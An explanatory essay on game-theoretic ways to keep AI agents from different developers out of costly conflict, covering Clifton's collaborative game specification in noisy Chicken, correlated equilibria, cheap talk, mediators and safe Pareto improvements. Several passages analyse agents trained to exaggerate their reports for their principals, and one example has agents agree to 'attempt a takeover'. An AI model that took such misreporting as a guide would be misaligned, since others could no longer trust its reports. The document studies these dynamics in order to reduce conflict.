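Clifton treated the choice of how much to bias the agents' reports as a game between their principals. Each principal trains its agent to shift its report in its own favour by a fixed amount of 0, s/3, 2s/3 or s, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. He set s at 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulated plays for the default policies and for each pair of shifts. The agents refused to combine their models if their reports differed by 8s or more, a cutoff he chose "by fiddling around". He noted that in real training the developers would optimise the cutoff too. He found that the principals' game had a single Nash equilibrium.

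A short calculation for the running example suggests that this equilibrium is where both principals choose the largest shift. If the agents accept each other's reports, only the difference between their shifts affects who wins. A player that shifts its report by s more than the other wins 76% of the time and averages +0.52, while the other averages -0.52. A difference of a third of s is enough to win 59% of the time. Each principal therefore does best with the largest shift, whatever the other chooses. When both choose it, the shifts cancel out, so each player wins half the time and averages almost exactly 0, compared with -2.5 under the default policies.

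So both agents lie as much as they can, but this does no harm because of two features of the set-up. The largest shift is the same for both players, so neither gains an advantage. Each agent also adds the same amount to every estimate, so the average of the two reports still contains everything the agents know. If an agent could report any number, it could announce the most favourable one it thought the other would accept, whatever its estimate. If both did this, the reports would contain no information about the prize.

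### How strict the cutoff should be

A cutoff of 8s is so loose that the agents almost never refuse. Even if both shade their reports by s, a refusal happens about once in 90,000 plays, so there was almost certainly none in Clifton's 1,000. He wrote that agents must sometimes refuse to agree in order to keep reports honest, but his simulation hardly tests this trade-off. The calculations below, which are not his, test it for the running example, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and no true advantage on either side.

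Suppose the agents report honestly and refuse when their reports differ by k times s or more. They crash if agent 1's error is positive, agent 2's is negative, and the two errors differ by at least k times s. The probability of this is F(k/√2) × [1 - F(k/√2)], where F is again the standard normal distribution function. When k is 0, they always refuse, and the crash rate is 25%, as before. It falls to 18% when k is 1 and to 7% when k is 2.

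The last column of the table gives the shift, out of Clifton's four, that is most profitable against an agent that reports honestly.

| Cutoff | Refusals, honest reports | Crash rate, honest reports | Most profitable shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 48% | 18% | None |
| 2s | 16% | 7% | None |
| 2.5s | 8% | 4% | None |
| 3s | 3% | 2% | A third of s |
| 4s | 0.5% | 0.2% | s |
| 8s | 1 in 65 million | 1 in 130 million | s |

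Reporting honestly is the best strategy only if the cutoff is below about 2.5s. In the example with errors of +0.6 and -0.2, with s at 0.5, a cutoff of 2.5s is 1.25. The honest reports differ by 0.8, so the agents accept them. If player 2 shades its report by 0.5, the gap grows to 1.3, and the agents reject the reports and crash.

Enforcing honesty in this way causes a crash in about 4% of plays, because honest reports sometimes differ by more than the cutoff. At an exact tie, agents that allowed for each other's errors without talking crashed less often, in 1.7% of plays. The mixed equilibrium has a crash rate of 1%. However, CGS picks the right winner more often when one side really has more to gain.

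A looser cutoff does better in the table only because Clifton's principals can't shift their agents' reports by more than s. If they could choose any fixed shift, then with a cutoff of 8s each would shift its agent's reports by about 2.7s, the point where a further increase would lose as much from refusals as it gained from extra wins. The crash rate would again be about 4%. With a cutoff of 12s, each would shift by about 4.7s, and the crash rate would be the same because the extra exaggeration would use up the extra tolerance.

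This suggests that verification could help without proving an entire model. Even if inspectors could confirm only that each report was within s of the agent's real estimate, the agents could use a very loose cutoff and would almost never crash. Both would exaggerate by the full amount allowed, and the exaggerations would cancel out. But the inspections would have to be equally strict for both sides. A developer whose agent had to be exact, facing one whose agent could exaggerate by s, would average -0.52.

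### The threat behind a refusal

The cutoff deters lying because the agents' default policies are so dangerous. With a cutoff of 2.5s and honest reports, if agent 1's report exceeds agent 2's by more than the cutoff, refusing leads to a crash 96% of the time, while accepting the report loses 1 at worst. An agent that could reconsider at this point would therefore accept, and a counterpart that expected this would have no reason to be honest. The refusal rule is a commitment to go straight in certain circumstances, and it has the same weakness as other threats that would harm the agent carrying them out.

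A milder fallback removes most of the deterrent against shading reports. Suppose the agents play the mixed equilibrium after a refusal, where each loses only 0.1 on average. With a cutoff of 2.5s, an agent facing an honest counterpart could then raise its average payoff from about -0.01 to +0.43 by shading its report by s.

The deterrent is stronger when a crash is worse for the agents. With a crash payoff of -100, the agents do best by being honest at cutoffs of up to about 4s, and they crash in roughly 0.3% of plays. Unlike the default policies alone, CGS can therefore take advantage of the severity of a crash if the developers adjust the cutoff to it.

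### Models that don't average well

Averaging suits noisy Chicken because both agents are estimating the same number and neither knows it better. It works less well when one agent knows its own payoffs. Suppose player 2's car has a reinforced front, so it would lose only 0.5 in a crash, but player 1 thinks it would lose the usual 10. Even if both report honestly, the averaged table lists that loss as 5.25. The agents might then agree that player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves. But player 2 would break the agreement, because it would lose 1 by swerving and only 0.5 in a crash.

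The agents could let each player's report determine that player's payoffs, but then every driver would claim to have a reinforced car. For such cases, Clifton proposes that the agents instead agree on a Bayesian game, including a common prior over what each agent might privately know. They would then agree on how common reinforced cars are instead of on whether this car is one. This would address the dangerous kind of disagreement in which each agent wrongly believes that it has a small known advantage. However, the agents would also have reasons to distort their reports about the prior, since player 2 gains if player 1 thinks that reinforced cars are common.

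Agents can't average models that list different actions. If only one agent's model includes a side road, the agents must first decide whether the common model should include it. Clifton allows for this by treating averaging as only one of the ways to combine models that agents might accept.

### Training agents to use CGS

Clifton suggests that a developer start with the training method and range of policies it would have used anyway, then add policies that carry out collaborative game specification (CGS). Each added policy has four parts: a way of reporting a private model, a set of acceptable methods for combining models, a rule for accepting or refusing the other agent's report, and a set of acceptable solutions for the combined game. Ordinary training then determines whether the agent learns to use these policies, and in what form. Two agents can reach an agreement only if they share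 at least one acceptable method and one acceptable solution.

The agents do not need explicit models. If an agent is a neural network that maps situations directly to actions, developers could try to extract a model that is consistent with its behaviour. Weak identifiability makes this difficult, because an agent could honestly report a model that fits its past behaviour but does not predict what it would do in a crisis.

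CGS could also provide examples for other systems to imitate. Some AI systems learn by copying a demonstrator, often a person, and would need many demonstrations of good bargaining. In a bargaining situation, the demonstrators would offer to use CGS, work out a common model with the other side, and apply an agreed solution to it. People with powerful AI tools might also use CGS to bargain with each other.

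Clifton sees two main practical obstacles. The first is that realistic models would be far more complicated than a four-cell table, and people would struggle to write them down. Such a model might describe how some part of the world would develop under each policy the agents could agree on, when neither agent can observe everything. He thinks that extracting models from trained agents could help. The second obstacle is that an agent has to report its model in a way that it expects will make it better off than following its default policy. He thinks that trying out different reporting policies in a high-quality simulator could help with this.

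No one seems to have published an implementation of collaborative game specification (CGS) in trained agents, or a test of it beyond Clifton's toy simulation, since 2021. In 2026, Ferguson and colleagues still described the case where each player independently solves its own conjectured game as little studied.

### The developers' game

In an appendix, Clifton describes training and deployment as a Bayesian game between two principals. Chance first draws an environment, such as a particular version of Chicken. Each agent receives private data about the environment, and its policy turns the data into an action. A principal's payoff from a pair of policies is the average result over the possible environments and data. The principals estimate these averages by simulating many encounters.

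Each principal chooses from a limited set of policies because searching every possible policy would take too much computing power. Clifton's goal is an equilibrium in which the agents use CGS, usually agree on a model, and do better than in any equilibrium of the default policies.

The common prior in this game comes from the training environments and from how the agents learn their models. Clifton assumes that both principals train on the same range of environments and that their agents will meet the same range after deployment, which he calls "extremely unrealistic". Suppose, for example, that developers set the cutoff at 2.5 times the typical error in training, but errors are twice as large in deployment. With honest reports, the crash rate would rise from about 4% to 15%, because the agents would mistake ordinary estimation errors for lies.

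The developers must also agree to use CGS. In noisy Chicken, a developer that adopts it alone neither gains nor loses, because its agent falls back on the default policy when the other agent can't take part. If the other agent also follows the default policy, the two still crash in a quarter of plays.

The developer could make its agent swerve whenever it meets a counterpart that doesn't use CGS. That would be safer, but it would reward the other developer for not using CGS, since an agent that refused to talk and always went straight would win every time. The fallback therefore has to be harsh enough to encourage participation and honest reporting, but mild enough to limit the damage when the other side doesn't take part. Clifton leaves open how much CGS could reduce the risk of conflict if developers did not coordinate.

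He also points out that the developers' game can have many equilibria, and that the developers may start from different priors. They could disagree about how to combine models or which solution to use, much as their agents would have disagreed about who should swerve. But developers have more time to talk than their agents may have in a crisis. stefan.torges argues that they are in a better position to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that succeed them, although success isn't guaranteed. Developers who want to prevent conflict can build separate but compatible systems, for which they could use CGS, or build one joint system. stefan.torges thinks a joint system seems preferable on altruistic grounds, and it would leave no second agent with a private model.

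### How a common model could make things worse

Agents that agree on a model may still end up in conflict, because the solution they choose may include conflict. Clifton cites Fearon's point that hidden information and unreliable promises can lead to war even in equilibrium. An agreement might also be enforced by punishing anyone who breaks it, and a false alarm could trigger the punishment. In the earlier game where 5% of cars were reinforced, agents that agreed on the equilibrium in which player 1 goes straight would crash in 5% of plays even if neither broke the agreement.

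The common model may also be wrong. Clifton imagines agents that underestimate how often warning systems falsely detect a nuclear launch. They might agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers, thinking that a launch would almost never happen. Averaging the agents' estimates reduces independent errors but not shared ones. In noisy Chicken, shared errors affect only who wins, but in the nuclear case they affect how likely a disaster is. Agents that have the same mistaken estimate also can't discover the mistake by noticing that they disagree.

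Clifton is also concerned that CGS training might teach an agent skills that it then uses outside bargaining. To take part, an agent needs to describe the world explicitly, assign values to outcomes and look for the plan with the highest expected value. Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that pursue a fixed goal in this way, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to very harmful plans.

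He therefore proposes that CGS be "alignment-preserving", meaning that adding it to a system does not make the system more likely to act against its developers' intentions. It should also preserve other safety properties, such as myopia (not pursuing long-term goals). He gives particular weight to properties that make catastrophic bargaining failures less likely, because they could help prevent the worst outcomes even if a system is misaligned.

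## Shared signals and talk before play

Collaborative game specification has the agents agree on a model to settle who should yield, but a coin can settle it without one. Suppose both agents see the same fair coin before they act, and both know that player 1 goes straight on heads and player 2 on tails. They never crash, and each averages 0, compared with -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium and -2.5 under Clifton's default policies. A traffic light works in much the same way, since a driver facing a red light expects the crossing traffic to keep moving.

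### Why the agents obey the coin

Nobody has to enforce the result. Suppose the coin lands heads and each player expects the other to obey it. Player 2 gets -1 by swerving and -10 by going straight, so disobeying would lower its payoff by 9. Player 1 gets +1 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so disobeying would lower its payoff by 1.

These margins protect the agents from small estimation errors. Under the default policies, a tiny error can reverse an agent's action, but with the coin, an error matters only if it is large enough to reverse one of the two comparisons above. In about 2% of plays of noisy Chicken with Clifton's standard deviation of 0.5, agent 1 underestimates its prize by more than 1. If the coin then assigns it to go straight, it prefers to swerve, as agent 2 does. A crash requires agent 2 to make the same mistake about agent 1's prize, conclude that agent 1 will swerve,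 and go straight when the coin assigns it to swerve. That would happen in about 1% of plays, or about once in 60,000 if the standard deviation were half as large.

An agent that doubts the other will obey the signal also has more reason to swerve, since going straight is the better choice only if the other is more than 90% likely to swerve.

The coin works less well when only one side knows some of the facts. Suppose player 2 may have a reinforced car, in which case it would rather crash than swerve and ignores the coin. If 5% of cars are reinforced, player 1 still does better by obeying a signal to go straight, and the players crash in 2.5% of plays. If 20% are reinforced, player 1 always swerves and player 2 always goes straight, as they would without the coin.

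### Recommendations that each player sees alone

The coin is a simple example of a correlated equilibrium, a rule that uses a shared random signal to recommend actions and that each player wants to obey if the other does. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that one of his examples was a game with three actions for each player. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used some of the same payoffs in a game of Chicken. Each player gets 6 if both swerve. If only one goes straight, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Both get 0 if they crash.

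A fair public coin would give each player an average of 4.5 in this game, less than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium. Aumann's signal gives each player an average of 5 if both obey it. Chance picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only player 1 goes straight, or only player 2 goes straight. Each player then learns its own recommended action but not the other's.

A player told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A player told to swerve can't tell whether the other has the same instruction. It averages 4 by obeying (half of 6 plus half of 2) and 3.5 by disobeying (half of 7 plus half of 0). If it learned that both had been told to swerve, it would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. The signal therefore works only if someone keeps each player's recommendation private, which a public coin doesn't require.

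Private recommendations raise the average in Aumann's game because mutual swerving has the highest total payoff. In the running example, every outcome except a crash totals 0, so no signal can beat the coin's average of 0 each. A private signal could still make the results less lopsided by telling both agents to swerve in up to 82% of plays and letting one of them win in the rest. At 82%, the outcomes match the mixed equilibrium with its crashes removed, but an agent told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so even a slight error could lead it to go straight. With the public coin, an agent told to swerve gets 9 more by obeying than by going straight.

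Some correlated equilibria are bad for the players. In the running example, a signal could tell both agents to go straight in 1 play out of 19 and only one of them in the other 18. An agent told to go straight would face a 10% chance of a crash, which is just low enough for it to obey. The agents would crash in 5.3% of plays, about five times as often as in the mixed equilibrium.

No correlated equilibrium of the running example has a crash rate above 5.3%. For every crash, there must be at least nine plays in which only player 1 goes straight and nine in which only player 2 does, or one of them would do better by swerving. This limit applies even to players who receive no signal, because Aumann proved that players' actions must follow a correlated equilibrium if they share a common prior and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows. Agents that meet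 these conditions and know the payoffs therefore can't crash in more than 5.3% of plays. Clifton's default-policy agents exceed this limit because they don't meet the conditions.

Aumann also considered players without a common prior. The definition still makes sense if each player uses its own probabilities, but it then rules out very little. Nearly any two-player game has such an equilibrium in which each player *expects* close to the highest payoff it could get. For example, two agents might watch the same coin while each believes that it lands in its own favour 99% of the time. Both would expect to average +0.98, and at least one would be badly wrong. They would still never crash, because once a public coin has landed, its odds no longer affect whether an agent wants to obey. The odds do matter when recommendations are private, because an agent told to swerve in the running example will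 go straight if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other was told to go straight. Agents from different developers are therefore safer with a signal that both can see.

### Agreeing on the coin and its odds

The agents must first accept the same coin. If there are two independent fair coins and each agent follows a different one, neither agent will yield in a quarter of plays, so they will crash as often as under the default policies.

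The agents must also accept the same odds. If the coin favours player 1 with probability q, player 1 averages 2q - 1 and player 2 averages 1 - 2q, so when the odds change, one player loses what the other gains. The agents would obey a coin with any odds, so their willingness to obey doesn't determine which odds to use. Agents that aim for the highest total payoff would disagree again, because agent 1 will want a coin that always favours player 1 if it overestimates that player's prize, and agent 2 will want one that always favours player 2 if it underestimates the same prize.

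A fixed 50% coin flip avoids this argument by ignoring the size of the prizes, but it loses some value when one side has more to gain. If winning is worth m more to player 1, the coin gives the prize to the wrong player half the time and loses m/2 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the coin still does better than the default policies until player 1's advantage reaches about two standard deviations. Honest agents using collaborative game specification would do better than the coin at much smaller advantages, but only the coin removes the reason to lie about the prize.

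In a forum thread, *Do you have a convention for selecting the "best" correlated equilibrium*, one commenter proposed using the Nash bargaining solution to choose an equilibrium in games where the players' positions differ. This solution measures each side's gain from what it would get without an agreement. Another commenter asked what that fallback should be in a game with several equilibria. The first replied that a 1953 paper by Nash covers this by having the players choose threats.

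In Chicken, the agreement depends heavily on what the agents would do without one. Suppose a crash has a payoff of -10 for player 1 and -5 for player 2. If the agents would otherwise use the default policies, player 1 would average -2.5 and player 2 would average -1.25. The Nash solution is then a weighted coin that favours player 2 81% of the time. Estimates of the crash payoffs had no effect on who went straight under the default policies, but they now affect who gets the better odds. Each developer would therefore want the other to believe that its own agent could survive a crash.

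Developers might find it easier to agree on a fair coin before they know which situations their agents will face. A developer that expects to have the larger stake as often as its rival has little reason to ask for a different arrangement, but one that expects to have the larger stake nearly always does have a reason to ask.

### Announcing what one will do

Agents without a coin could tell each other what they intend to do. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that cheap talk could achieve partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the firms' interests conflicted even slightly. In *Notes on Item 30*, Rasmusen's (2001) notes on Farrell's article, the key step is that when one firm says "In" and the other says "Out", the messages show which will enter.

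The size of the effect depends on the payoffs. In a simpler numerical example than Farrell's general case, a firm that enters alone gets 2, and the firm that stays out gets 1. If both enter or both stay out, they get nothing. Without talk, each firm enters with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and they fail to coordinate 56% of the time. With one round of talk, both firms announce "In" or "Out" at the same time. If the announcements differ, the firms do what they announced, and if they match, the firms return to the mixed equilibrium. Each firm then says "In" 80% of the time, and the failure rate falls to 38%. Each further round helps less, because the firms hold out more when they know they will get another chance to talk, and the failure rate never falls below one third.

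Talk of this kind has no effect in the running example. Rasmusen points out that Farrell's argument assumes that a firm does better by staying out if the other firm enters than if both stay out. In Chicken, the opposite is true, since an agent that swerves gets -1 if the other goes straight and 0 if both swerve. Suppose the agents follow the same procedure as the firms. If their announcements match, they play the mixed equilibrium and each gets -0.1 on average. If the announcements differ, the agent that announced "straight" gets +1 and the other gets -1. Each agent therefore always announces "straight", and the crash rate stays at 1%.

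A harsher fallback would make the announcements informative. If the agents used the default policies whenever their announcements matched, each would announce "straight" only 70% of the time, and the crash rate would fall from 25% to 14.5%. But this fallback, like refusing suspicious reports, relies on a threat that an agent would rather not carry out.

The agents can also use talk to toss a coin. Each announces "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and player 1 goes straight if the announcements match. As long as one agent chooses at random, the other can't change the odds, so it gains nothing by lying. The agents need a way to stop either one from waiting to hear the other's announcement. More generally, Forges and Ray cite results showing that, under suitable assumptions, players can achieve the outcomes of correlated equilibria through direct messages alone.

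### What a mediator adds

A fair coin coordinates the agents, but its outcome doesn't depend on how much each wants to win. *A Battle-of-the-Sexes Game with Incomplete Information* (Banks and Calvert, 1992) examines the resulting trade-off in a game where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and each has private information about its payoffs. An efficient arrangement has to avoid coordination failures while favouring a player with high stakes.

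Asking the agents about their stakes doesn't work, because they gain by exaggerating. Suppose each agent in Chicken privately knows whether its prize is worth 1 or 3, and the two values are equally likely. A mediator, a neutral third party that takes reports and makes recommendations, tells the agent with the higher reported prize to go straight and tosses a coin to choose if the reports are equal. Against an honest rival, an agent with the lower prize averages -0.5 if it tells the truth and +0.5 if it claims the higher prize. Both agents will therefore always claim the higher prize, and the mediator will always toss a coin.

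A better mediator has to coordinate the players less, or favor high stakes less, to make honesty worthwhile. Banks and Calvert derived conditions that the best such mediator must meet, and showed exactly when efficiency requires a mediator. They also found that these communications need privacy but not enforcement. As in Aumann's example, the players obey because it is in their interest, given what they know.

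*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) compared mediation with direct talk as ways of preventing conflict between parties with private information. Mediation reduced the risk of conflict more than direct talk did when conflict was intense or the private information was significant. It did so because the mediator did not report exactly what it had heard. An agent that tells its rival that it has little to gain encourages the rival to go straight, but it can be more candid with a mediator that passes the information on imprecisely.

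Li, Yang and Zhang (2016), in *Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information*, found that players who talk directly can reveal some of their private information through ranked messages, though the higher messages are less precise than the lower ones and some miscoordination remains. In some conditions, players revealed more to each other this way than they would have to a mediator that couldn't commit in advance to how it would use their messages. A mediator between AI agents would therefore be more useful if both developers could check its procedure and be sure the mediator would follow it.

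### Do people follow recommendations?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested four signals on 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each person played 40 rounds of Chicken against changing opponents, 20 with private recommendations and 20 without. Everyone knew the odds of each pair of recommendations and knew that following them was optional. Each player got 7 points if both swerved and 0 if both went straight. If only one went straight, that player got 9 and the other got 3. The experimenters paid a dollar a point for two randomly chosen rounds.

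With the fair coin, each player could infer the other's recommendation from their own. The second signal, like Aumann's, gave equal chances to three outcomes, in which both players swerve or one of the two goes straight alone. The third was a correlated equilibrium, but its average payoff was poor because 20% of the time it recommended that both players go straight. The fourth recommended that both swerve 80% of the time. It would have given the highest average payoff if everyone had obeyed, but it wasn't an equilibrium, since a player told to swerve did better by going straight.

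| Signal | Average payoff if all obey | Obeyed "swerve" | Obeyed "go straight" | Crash rate | Actual average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Fair coin | 6 | 78% | 57% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Aumann's type | 6.33 | 73% | 74% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Both go straight 20% of the time | 4.8 | 63% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| Both swerve 80% of the time | 6.8 | 61% | 51% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

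Players who ignored the signals and used the mixed equilibrium would have matched 60% of recommendations to swerve and 40% of recommendations to go straight. Players clearly exceeded these rates only under the first two signals. By the last five rounds, players under the fourth signal obeyed only 23% of recommendations to go straight. People therefore didn't simply do what the experimenters suggested, and they mostly disregarded a valid equilibrium that would have left them worse off. The coin had the lowest crash rate and the highest average payoff, but the payoff differences between the four signals were not statistically significant.

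Even the coin prevented less than a third of the crashes, because both players obeyed it in only 45% of pairs. At this level of obedience, a player in the running example who was told to go straight would do better by swerving. If 22% of players told to swerve went straight instead, a player told to go straight would average about -1.45 by obeying and -0.22 by swerving. However, players would probably obey an instruction to swerve more often in the running example, because disobeying it lowers a player's payoff by 9, compared with only 3 in the experiment.

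*Recommended play and correlated equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) tested a version of Chicken in which each player got 39 if both swerved and 3 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 9 and the other got 48. 25% of the time, both players were told to swerve. Otherwise, one was told to go straight and the other to swerve. If both had always obeyed, each would have averaged 31.1, compared with 20.4 in the mixed equilibrium. According to Duffy and Feltovich, people followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff, but less than they would have by always obeying.

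Cason and Sharma then had people play against robots that always followed recommendations. The players now followed their own recommendations closely enough to produce the correlated equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that people had disobeyed because they weren't sure what the other player expected, rather than because they cared about the other's payoff. Duffy and Feltovich thought the results showed that concern for others and simple mistakes also had some effect. AI agents that could verify each other's policies would be in a similar position to the people who faced the robots.

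Forges and Ray review later experiments on what makes people follow a signal. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017) found that more people coordinated when a public signal named the actions than when it used a code. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal (2018) found that people followed recommendations less often when the payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by disobeying. A coin toss may therefore have the least influence when one side has much more to lose by accepting the result.

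People may also refuse to adopt a signal. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) asked pairs of players to commit to a random device before learning what it would choose for them. Their games weren't Chicken, and each had only one equilibrium, which paid less than the device did on average. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted the device, although about 70% of people accepted a lottery that mimicked it when choosing alone.

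## Commitments that make a failure to agree less costly

A fair coin toss can settle who yields in Chicken, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that if each player expects the other to yield, neither will think the toss is an improvement. Players may also claim to expect this when they don't, since the claim puts pressure on the rival. But both would like a crash to do less damage, whatever they believe about who will yield. Another kind of commitment therefore changes only what happens if neither agent yields.

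### Programs that read each other

Each side will accept such a change only if the other does too, so its commitment has to depend on the other's. Game theorists study such commitments in program games, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

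The same device works in Chicken, but it doesn't determine who yields. Two identical programs could follow a fair coin when they face each other and go straight against any other program. A player who submitted a different program would get -1 at best. But it is also an equilibrium if both programs always let player 1 win when they face each other and go straight against any other program.

Agents can also crash when their principals submit programs that can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with two AI assistants arranging a meeting, and it carries over to Chicken. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that goes straight unless its rival's program is "always go straight", in which case it swerves. This choice is plausible because it beats programs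 that yield and avoids a crash with one that never does. The best response to it is "always go straight". If both principals reason this way, both submit "always go straight" and their agents crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given what that player believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

### Improving an outcome that nobody can predict

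Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, asked what principals could do if they had no idea how their agents would play. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. In their 2021 draft, if only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither demands it, each gets 1. If both demand it, they fight a war and each gets -3. Each country could also demand the desert or refrain without raising an army, but an unarmed country is open to invasion, so both always arm.

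The countries can do better by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must act as if a clash of unarmed demands were worth -3. The commissions then face the same choice and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the countries actually get 1 each instead of -3. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

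Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which they define as a new game for the agents to play that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original game would have. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) uses the term more broadly for any change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

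The certainty depends on two assumptions. If one action is worse than another whatever the rival does, the agents never choose it, and removing it doesn't change how they play. They also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. The second assumption is open to doubt, because people often coordinate on an option with a prominent label. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters.

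They also point out a limit specific to Chicken. The drivers in the original story win admiration because they risk their lives, so removing the danger would remove the prize. A dispute over territory or resources doesn't have this problem, because these have value however the parties settle it.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are one form of SPI. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about something new than about the agent's original goal, so that others will threaten the new thing instead. The idea goes back at least to Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites.

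In the earlier threat example, the target lost 100 if the threatener carried out its threat. Suppose the target delegates its decisions to a successor that considers the destruction of a worthless statue slightly worse than the original disaster. Threatening the statue now works as well as the old threat did. If the threatener again overestimates the target's belief in the threat, the successor refuses and the threatener destroys the statue. The target's principal then loses nothing it originally cared about, rather than losing 100.

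The threatener needs a reason to threaten the statue instead. In DiGiovanni's more precise version, the target responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an original threat that was slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. For example, it might give in to a surrogate threat that would lower the threatener's payoff by 10 if carried out as often as to an original one that would lower it by 10.1. The threatener then gets the same concessions but loses slightly less when it carries out a threat, so its demands hardly change. If the threatener doubts that the target will respond this way, the target can offer a larger margin. The target doesn't have to change its preferences, as long as it reliably responds to threats as if it had.

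Only one side has to adopt a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another one-sided example, in which two robots share a resource that the second one manages. The first robot would steal some of the resource, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The robots must also choose which of two projects to work on, and their owners disagree about which is better. If the first owner commits its robot not to steal, the second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, but the robots might then choose a different project. The first owner therefore also gives its robot artificial payoffs that keep the choice of project the same.

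### Renegotiating after a clash

Renegotiation is a form of SPI in which both sides keep their original demands but agree on a less harmful result if the demands clash. DiGiovanni imagines two agents, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor. A's program demands a 50% share, while B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The renegotiating versions of these programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, each proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the programs carry them out. Each program behaves as its original version would against a program that doesn't renegotiate.

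The milder result could also come from a simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, and if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its outcome instead of fighting. DiGiovanni lists single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though with important differences.

An agent could instead promise to drop its demand whenever it conflicted with the other side's. However, a rival that knew this would demand more. With renegotiation, the agent accepts only a milder form of failure, so it does not give way to the rival's demand.

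### How a milder failure can make agents bolder

In the running example, suppose both agents commit to a result worth -1 each, the same as the payoff for conceding, whenever both would have gone straight. Clifton's default-policy agents go straight together in a quarter of plays, so if they behave as before, each averages -0.25 instead of -2.5. Neither has to change its demands or correct its estimate of the prize. Agents that seldom crash gain less, and those in the mixed equilibrium would average -0.01 instead of -0.1.

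These figures assume that the agents keep behaving as if a crash were worth -10. The table shows what happens if they respond to the real payoffs instead. Its last row replaces a crash with a simulated contest that each side has an even chance of winning.

| Result if both go straight | Average payoff, default policies | Average payoff if both always go straight | Gain from going straight over swerving, if the rival goes straight |
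| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real crash, -10 each | -2.5 | -10 | -9 |
| A mild failure, -1 each | -0.25 | -1 | 0 |
| A simulated contest, averaging 0 each | 0 | 0 | +1 |

With a mild failure worth -1, going straight is never worse than swerving. Both actions give -1 if the rival goes straight, and going straight gives +1 instead of 0 if the rival swerves. Agents that noticed this would both go straight every time and average -1, which is better than the -2.5 of the default policies but ten times the loss in the mixed equilibrium. Agents that started in the mixed equilibrium, where each goes straight 10% of the time, would be worse off than before if each began going straight more than about 32% of the time.

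A smaller reduction in damage has the same problem. Halving the cost of a crash from 10 to 5 doubles each agent's average loss in the mixed equilibrium from 0.1 to 0.2, because both go straight more often. DiGiovanni therefore describes the aim as reducing the costs of conflict while bargaining as if those costs had not changed.

The simulated contest looks best in the table, but if both agents always go straight, it amounts to a coin toss and would fail for the same reason a coin toss can. An agent that expected its rival to swerve would have got +1, but the rival can now get an average of 0 by holding out instead of -1 by conceding. If the result when both go straight is worth -1 to each agent instead, a rival that is sure the agent will go straight gains nothing by holding out, though it may still gamble that the agent will swerve.

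### Keeping demands where they were

Participation independence is one way to rule out bolder behaviour. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. Suppose an agent goes straight 10% of the time against a rival that refuses to take part, but always goes straight against one that takes part. The rival averages -0.1 by refusing and -1 by taking part, so it will refuse. If the agent goes straight 10% of the time in both cases, the rival can't do worse by taking part.

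Foreknowledge independence is stricter, because it requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent faces a rival that goes straight half the time. Without an SPI, the agent should swerve, for an average of -0.5. But if it is more than 89% sure that the rival will accept a mild failure worth -1, it does better by going straight. If it commits to going straight whether or not the rival takes part, it satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have swerved had it known that the rival would refuse. If the rival refuses, the agent averages -4.5.

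DiGiovanni finds the case for participation independence simpler, because it directly protects a rival that is deciding whether to take part. He is less certain of the exact argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that giving one AI an SPI could not backfire by making that AI more aggressive towards others that don't use SPIs.

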